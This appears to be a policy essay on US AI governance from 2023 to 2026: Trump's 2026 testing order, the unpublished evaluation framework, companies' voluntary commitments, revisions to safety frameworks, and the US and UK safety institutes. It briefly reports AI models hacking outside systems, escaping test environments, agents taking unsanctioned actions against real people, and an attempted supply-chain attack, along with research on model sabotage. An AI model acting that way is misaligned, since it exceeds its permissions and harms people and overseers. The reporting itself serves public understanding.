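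The section on frontier models in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", in practice companies and agencies that get access before the public does. The government also helps choose these partners. Trump ruled out using this section to create any mandatory licensing or approval requirement.

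Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that he could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without citing a statute. The order does not cite one. It also provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for 2027 for the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the order directed it to set up.

### How voluntary the review turned out to be

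Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government effectively took both models off the market, then worked with Anthropic on security before they came back. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the department to help restore access.

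OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on June 26, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. It released the model broadly on July 9, after the administration had approved the launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the program is voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

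That conclusion seems right about the pressure, though the term "licensing" goes further than the evidence supports. A licensing system has rules, an application and some way to appeal. The government had an export power it had used once, and companies had a strong incentive to cooperate and little idea where the limits were. TechTarget also raises another reason for federal contractors to take part. The power to hold back a model came from export law, so revoking Order 14409 would not remove it.

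### The framework that nobody published

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that they had met the deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for covered models. It does not classify the framework, but the official said the government does not have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

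On August 4 the White House went through the framework's text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Public knowledge of the text comes mostly from people at such meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) from that day reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. To qualify, a model must be "state-of-the-art" and carry national security risks, neither of which the text clearly defines. During a review, companies would have to limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review.

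A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that companies could not photograph or scan the final version of the framework, so they were partly relying on memory. According to one source, its definition of a frontier model amounted to the government telling companies that they would know one when they made one. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents. This gap was conspicuous because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had then disclosed three break-ins by its own models.

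Safety advocates and opponents of regulation both objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," in a post quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor in *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* that Trump's team seemed headed for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew little about.

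The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. In September it received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Under an agreement that month, the government was supposed to hand over more. The Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers.

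### Did advocates bring it back?

The immediate cause of the order was Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities set off the process that led to it, according to the Center for American Progress. The timing fits. Treasury officials and bank chiefs were among the first to react, and the order gives the Treasury and the NSA leading roles. It seems to have been driven more by alarm about national security and the banks than by a campaign.

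Some sources credit advocates with influencing the order. Ball called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" inside the administration and a significant loss for Sacks's side. He thought the order was a mistake, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the safety side. The LessWrong post also says that Politico presented the order as a victory for safety advocates and a way for them to keep pushing. Ball was describing government officials, though. They may count as advocates themselves, but their win doesn't show that outside groups or funders changed the result.

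Some advocates were also dissatisfied. When the draft seemed to have been abandoned, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts catastrophic outcomes from AI, agreed with Ball that its particular scheme was probably worse than nothing. The post's author welcomed the order mainly because the alternative was no federal action, and regretted that the country had passed up the more carefully debated safety provisions in Biden's order and California's SB 1047. The author also suspected that the order only announced what was already happening in private.

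Advocates probably deserve more credit for the form of the administration's response than for the fact that it responded. A president frightened by a model that could hack would have wanted to act without their help. But by 2026 government testing before release was a familiar idea, the institute had agreements with the main developers, and companies expected to be asked to take part. Without that groundwork, the administration might have relied on export controls alone.

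### The two orders side by side

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports on training, security and test results | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
| Statute behind that duty | Defense Production Act | None named |
| Models covered | Published threshold of 10^26 operations, whether the model is open or closed | Classified threshold for cyber ability; the framework reportedly covers only closed models |
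| Main risks | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, loss of human control | Cyberattack |
| Who tests | The developer, which reports its results | The government, with the NSA deciding which models count |
| What the public sees | Thresholds and testing guidance, but not companies' reports | The order itself, but not the threshold or the framework |

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the White House called Biden's approach top-down and its own "hand-in-hand with American industry". The text of the two orders supports this contrast, but in practice it nearly reverses. Biden's order required companies to share information but gave officials no way to stop a release. Trump's order requires nothing, yet within six weeks of its signing the government had taken two models off the market and slowed the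 launch of a third.

Trump's 2026 order is stronger on testing because it lets officials examine models directly, whereas under Biden's order the government would mostly have read about tests that companies ran on their own models. But Trump's officials are looking for a much narrower set of dangers, so a model that was ordinary at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses could fall outside the order. A separate memorandum that Trump signed three days later does address control. According to the Congressional Research Service, it says that AI systems used for national security should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it applies only to the government's own systems.

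Both orders kept company test results from the public, and the 2026 order is more secretive about everything else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside checks for mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors. Secrecy also makes the framework harder to defend, because the public can't tell whether a later version is weaker.

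### Wiped out, or mostly absorbed?

The "wiped out" reading fits the duties on private companies. The reporting requirement ended before it had a permanent rule, and the cloud rule never took effect. From January 20, 2025, to June 2, 2026, no presidential order asked frontier developers for anything comparable. That gap of 498 days was longer than the 448 days Biden's order lasted. Even now, no federal rule requires a company to tell the government about planned training runs or how it protects its model weights.

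The documents support the "mostly absorbed" reading, but the part of the order that AI safety advocates had most wanted disappeared. NIST's finished guides stayed available, and the memos on government use came back under new numbers with much of their content. Most of what survived was voluntary or bound only the government. Many of the order's tasks had been finished or replaced, but they varied so much in importance that counting them would probably understate the effect of the revocation.

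The 2026 order doesn't settle which reading is right. It revived the aim of letting the government learn about dangerous models early, but through a method Biden never ordered. Its legal basis is also weaker than that of the reporting duty, and a president who takes office in 2029 could cancel it as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's order.

California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order, probably because the order had made it the obvious figure to copy. The federal framework may use it too. Ball guesses that officials classified their benchmarking process to hide that they could not agree on a better one.

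## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

Trump cancelled Biden's AI order, but only the AI companies could withdraw the promises they had made to Biden's White House three months before it. They have since made two more rounds of promises to governments, one in Seoul in 2024 and one to Trump in 2026, and several have published detailed safety policies of their own. The change of president had little effect on any of these commitments, which depended more on whether each company still wanted to keep them once doing so became expensive.

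### Eight promises to the Biden White House

Seven companies signed up in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and in it the companies promised to:

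1. test their models, with help from outside experts, for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattack, self-replication and bias
2. work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help users tell when audio or images come from AI
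6. publish reports on what each major new model can and can't do, including its safety tests
7. prioritize research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer

The promises had no deadlines, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them. The companies meant the promises to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most powerful model, since few of the new signatories were likely to overtake GPT-4.

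### Grading the sixteen signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the pledge. The promise on societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy, and protected children. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

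The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies from the first round averaged 69 percent and the eight from the second 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the promises. If they are right, some of the high scores reflect what companies were already doing before they signed.

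A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the promise about model reports required companies to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The abstract gives the average for that promise as 17 percent. The results section gives 22.9 percent, which can't be right, because the average can't exceed 21 percent if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks. The 34 percent average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is more damning, because a reward scheme is useless if outsiders don't know about it.

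Some of the high scores also need discounting. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated content partly because those that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Membership in a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute was enough to earn all sixteen the point for joining an information-sharing forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through testing agreements with the institute. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would presumably have done in its marketing without a pledge.

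So the study documents what companies disclosed well, but it is weak evidence of what the pledge changed. As an easy remedy for the next round, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report after six months what it has done to meet each promise.

### The Seoul promise not to build

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the next, stricter round of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Nine had also signed the White House pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

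*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk from a model, describe how the company would keep risks below them, and explain what it would do if a model crossed one. If they could not keep risks below the thresholds, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". None of them made a stronger promise to a government in the other two rounds.

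Anyone could check whether a company had met the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025). Ten belonged to original signatories, including xAI, which had released a draft on February 10 as the French summit opened. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were not on the list.

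The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also ranked Anthropic first, with a B-minus. It found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

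Anthropic scored 80 percent in Wang and colleagues' study and 34 percent in Stelling and colleagues', but the scores are compatible because they measure different things. Wang's team looked for any evidence that a company had done what it promised, and gave credit generously, while Stelling's team judged whether its written plans would satisfy a mature safety industry. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Their more serious complaint is that commitments are often worded too vaguely for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that promises to stop at a threshold also sets the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it.

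The Seoul text also let companies revise their approaches if they publicly explained why. They had to describe how, "if at all", outsiders helped assess their compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no external body could object or demand a justification when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025.

### The accord with Trump

Six companies signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both earlier rounds, did not sign. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

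In the accord, the companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The outside audit goes further than the earlier pledges, because the 2023 signatories had agreed to let outside experts test their models, but no company had agreed to let an auditor check whether its own controls worked. Another new promise is to ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding months, in which models got out of their test environments.

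The outside auditor reports to the company's board. Neither Mascellino nor webindia123 mentions a deadline, a duty to publish the auditor's findings, or a promise to hold back a dangerous model. The accord fits on a page, so they probably didn't miss one. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Basu writes that David Sacks treated the work as finished. An internal checking team won't help much if executives can ignore it, and Basu notes that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

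| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Central promise | Test models, share information, protect weights, publish reports | Publish a framework with risk thresholds and don't build what can't be kept below them | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None reported |
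| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody, though anyone can see whether a framework exists | An auditor that reports to the company's own board |
| Promise to stop | No | Yes, in the extreme | None reported |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to stop predated Seoul. It was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, published on September 19, 2023, which was the first framework of its kind from any company. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher ones largely blank until it knew more.

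Anthropic's central promise was to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. They quote Anthropic's own description of the policy, in which it promised the public "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

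Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the promise's thirteenth month, version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, widened the exception to cover ordinary competition. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own and would then press the US government to regulate. This was in a footnote, and many readers went on believing that the promise was unconditional.

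Smaller changes eased requirements that Anthropic had just missed or was about to face. According to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company completed a round of safety tests three days after its three-month limit. Version 2.0 then extended the limit to six months. Version 2.2, from May 14, 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and rushed testing probably is worse testing.

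The policy changed what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is judging itself when it credits the policy for these safeguards, but they do exist, and without a written standard the company would have found it easier to release the model before finishing them.

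### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits the promise, which had lasted 889 days, nearly twice as long as Biden's order. The company now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its rivals do from "industry-wide recommendations", which it will "strive to advance". It publishes its future plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards", not as hard commitments.

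In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explains that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous results were not persuasive. Governments had also lost interest in safety and turned to competitiveness. Some of the safeguards for more powerful models were beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organization, judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

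These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic stops alone, less careful competitors will take the lead and the world may be no safer. Williams and Freund find this convincing. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

For example, two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, AI that compresses two years of progress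 into one. Anthropic could have dropped it because it couldn't measure it, or because its models were approaching it. Anthropic still published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, which supports the more charitable interpretation for that model.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, once ran Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Politicians tend not to repeal their own policies, but here an advocate led the effort to drop a promise that advocates prized. One of his reasons was that enough regulation to solve the competition problem "isn't looking likely". Less than two months later, alarm over Anthropic's own Mythos model led the White House to draft an order on testing before release. The order was much weaker than the regulation Karnofsky had in mind, but the political forecast behind version 3.0 was already starting to look too pessimistic.

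### What Anthropic added, and what critics say

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. In each, it must describe how its models could cause harm, what safeguards are in place, how high the overall risk is, and why it decided to go ahead. The reports also cover models that only its own staff can use, if they pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that does this in a structured way. Anthropic also kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to try to match any rival that adopts better safeguards at a similar cost.

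Version 3.0 required an independent reviewer to examine a report only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. In February the company said that its current models did not yet meet these conditions.

Williams and Freund list several objections. Dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have been a powerful warning to the world, and publishing a report that the risk is too high, along with a defense of the release, will not get the same attention. Rivals that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's may use the change as an excuse to loosen their own without adding new reporting. Some people feel misled, since Anthropic knew many readers thought the promise was binding and didn't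 correct them. If the problem is that no company can safely stop alone, then Anthropic should be pressing much harder for regulation.

Even so, the two researchers went from a negative first reaction to a mostly positive view. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. In their account, the company could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly and explained why.

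How much advocates lost depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. If it would not have, they lost a useful way to embarrass the company but little actual protection. If there was a fair chance that it would have, they lost the strongest safeguard any company had offered. Nobody can settle this, because a situation that called for a pause never arose.

"Openly" also needs qualifying. Anthropic's announcement explains the new structure at length without using the word "pause". Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared version 3.0 with version 2.2 commitment by commitment and counted 86 material changes, meaning changes to things like a commitment's scope, its trigger, or how firmly it binds the company. Of these, 56 weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document, 4 strengthened one, and 26 added a new one. For 58 of the 86, a reader of the announcement could not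 have worked out exactly what had changed. The announcement named the general area of 31 of these and did not mention the other 27, which included the end of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for most of its revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

### Since February 2026

Version 3.1, from April 2, clarified that Anthropic remains "free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems" even when the policy doesn't require it. The company says this was already true of version 3.0. Pausing had changed from a promise to an option that any company has. The update also clarified that the AI research threshold refers to doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity, which would probably double sooner.

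On April 29 Anthropic released version 3.2, which lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the company's directors, ask for an external review of a Risk Report. The trust must also approve the reviewers. This fixes part of Williams and Freund's complaint, because Anthropic's managers no longer decide alone when outsiders look at their work. Version 3.3, from May 26, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers have to check the redline to learn whether the threshold became stricter or looser.

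Anthropic's list had eight versions at that point, and Zhu counted nine in September, so the company has probably revised the policy again.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest

Zhu's study covers seven companies and twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 710 commitments, decided the disputed cases himself, and checked the results with further runs of the models. No one else independently classified any of the commitments, so the counts are approximate. They also give every commitment equal weight, so the loss of the pause promise counts no more than a change to a reporting schedule.

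| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

OpenAI's framework weakened in about the same proportion as Anthropic's. OpenAI published it as a "beta" in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. In the beta, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Version 2 kept only an optional clause about third-party evaluation, a change that is not among the twelve OpenAI listed. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a provision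 much like the exception Anthropic had widened six months earlier.

Google DeepMind has both weakened and strengthened its framework. In version 3.0, it changed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old wording referred to a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024, while the new wording refers only to "historical rates". DeepMind described its capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement, but without a number or a comparison period, it will be easier to argue that a model falls short of the threshold. In version 3.1, DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened. xAI is the least transparent of the group, since it has published no explanation for any of its revisions.

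Zhu's headline figure is that 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs weakened, removed or moved them. When new commitments are included, weakenings make up just under half of the 480 material changes in his table. Either figure could mislead, because Meta alone added 57 commitments, and new commitments tend to be about processes and reports, while several of the lost ones limited what a company would build or release. Readers could not identify 70 percent of the weakenings from the company's own account, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Zhu does not call this concealment, because the people who write the announcements may just be more excited about what they have added.

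These clauses allow a company to loosen its safeguards if a rival does so first. So far, other companies have not generally rushed to copy Anthropic. In their 2026 revisions, Google DeepMind and Meta each strengthened slightly more existing commitments than they weakened, although xAI weakened more than it strengthened.

### When the pledge weakens and its form becomes law

Williams and Freund say that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. Anthropic, which has an interest in the claim, says the same. The California legislature acknowledged the companies' voluntary frameworks in its findings, which supports the claim at least for that state.

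Anthropic dropped its promise to pause 54 days after SB 53's duties took effect. The law did not prevent this because it lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains, in the company's words, a "voluntary framework". Outsiders cannot easily follow changes to the compliance framework. Zhu found that its list of changes describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its website.

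A law that holds companies to their own safety commitments also gives them a reason to make fewer. Lawyers at every large developer will have noticed this, though Anthropic does not cite it as a reason for version 3.0 and nothing shows that it was one. The duty to justify changes hasn't obviously made them easier to follow. Readers couldn't fully identify 60 percent of the material changes in the three revisions with a company account that came out before January 2026, and 67 percent in the five since, though eight revisions are too few to prove anything. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction, since a company can satisfy the present rule by explaining its reasons in general terms.

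Whether the pledges survived depends on which part of them mattered. The 2023 signatories said their promises would last until regulation took over, so they intended a statute to replace them. The practice of writing down dangerous capabilities and publishing a plan for them has survived, and it is stronger now than in 2023. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI did this by choice, and now California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that doesn't. The promise to stop has not survived at Anthropic, and the reports of the 2026 accord don't mention one. If advocates wanted frameworks mainly so that a company would hold back a model it couldn't make safe, the law has mostly preserved the frameworks without that commitment.

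The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which have no end date, still include the promise to stop. That promise is hard to reconcile with version 3.0 of the company's safety policy, under which Anthropic can publish a report that judges the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still release its next model. The company could answer that the commitments allow signatories to change their approaches as long as they explain the changes, and that it has explained its own at length. The British and South Korean governments gave nobody the authority to decide whether that answer is adequate.

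## The US and UK AI safety institutes

The US and UK AI safety institutes, which the two governments announced in the same week of November 2023, are the outsiders best placed to check whether AI companies keep their promises. They test models that developers choose to hand over, but they cannot give companies orders, and no statute protects either institute.

The OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026) traces the British institute to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which started work in April 2023. The American institute came later, growing out of Biden's AI order, and sits inside NIST, the standards agency. By the end of 2024 the two were doing much the same work. According to the blog of the British institute (UK AISI), they agreed in April 2024 to test models together. By December they had published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their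 governments then renamed them less than four months apart, and after that the two institutes diverged.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: name | Foundation Model Taskforce, then AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, from February | AI Security Institute |
| US: name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from June | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), from the autumn |
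| UK: remit | Severe risks and harms to society | Unchanged | Severe risks with security implications, plus crime; bias and free speech excluded | Unchanged |
| US: remit | Safety tests and technical guidance | Unchanged | Security tests, assessing rivals' models, opposing foreign regulation | Same duties, with "SI" in place of "AI" |
| Legal basis of both | No statute | No statute | No statute | No statute; a House committee has approved a US bill |
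| UK: money and staff | £100m for the taskforce | Over 30 technical researchers by May | About £66m a year | Almost six times the US body's funding and over three times its staff |
| US: money | No budget of its own | $10m | $10m, plus about $5m from a loan | $10m, plus about $5m from the loan |
| UK: access to models | Voluntary | Pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | Pre-release tests; wider agreement with Google DeepMind | New agreement with Microsoft |
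| US: access to models | None yet | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreements continue | Old agreements renegotiated; new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| UK: published output | Progress reports | Free testing software, joint tests | Research agenda, first trends report | Tests of leading American models, alignment research, a report on its own incident |
| US: published output | None | Joint tests, draft guidance on misuse | Second draft on misuse, a test of DeepSeek's models | Tests of Chinese models, draft guidance on measuring risk |

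### Britain drops the word "safety"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. The timing made it easy to read the change as a gesture to Washington, but Kyle denied that the work was changing. In his ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the name better reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on". He gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. He said free speech and bias were matters for other parts of his department.

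Critics saw the change as a retreat. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's work. The OECD, whose entry also gets the month of the renaming wrong, says the government broadened the remit. The three accounts therefore disagree on whether the remit stayed the same, shrank or grew.

The critics were right about the institute's stated remit. When the government launched the institute in 2023, it listed biased outputs and discrimination among the harms to society that the institute would study. Kyle was closer to the truth about the work the staff did. The institute's blog index has 25 posts from before the renaming, and none of their titles mentions bias. The closest is a 2024 study of whether people want AI systems to behave like humans.

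The institute published more after the renaming, which suggests that the new name didn't mark a broader retreat. The index has 72 posts from then to late October 2026, or about three and a half a month, up from about two. Blog posts are a crude measure, but the institute also kept working on subjects that have little to do with spies and criminals, including the one AI safety advocates care most about, systems that escape control. In November 2025 it reported on tests for misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, in three Claude models, one of them before release. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants for alignment research under a program with £27 million in total funding. In April it published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

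This fits a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that gets less attention than Kyle's speech. In it, Kyle (2025) accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and the institute has since published work on fraud and on child abuse images. He also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country. But staff kept studying subjects that seem to have little to do with security, such as whether chatbots mislead voters and whether AI makes office workers more productive.

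The institute has also published bad news about itself. In 2026 it disclosed that during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it followed up with an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. A government trying to wind down safety work quietly would have had good reason to keep these findings private.

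The UK institute has outlasted a change of governing party and at least two changes of prime minister. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it, Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it, and it now works under another Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham. These changes were an easier test than the one its American counterpart faced in January 2025, because neither new prime minister had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy.

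### Two new names in Washington

The Trump administration nearly kept the word "safety" in the US AI Safety Institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May that a draft press release gave the renamed institute largely the same responsibilities as before. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center stayed inside NIST (NIST, 2025).

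Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). His group wanted Congress to fund the center, so it had a reason to describe the change favorably.

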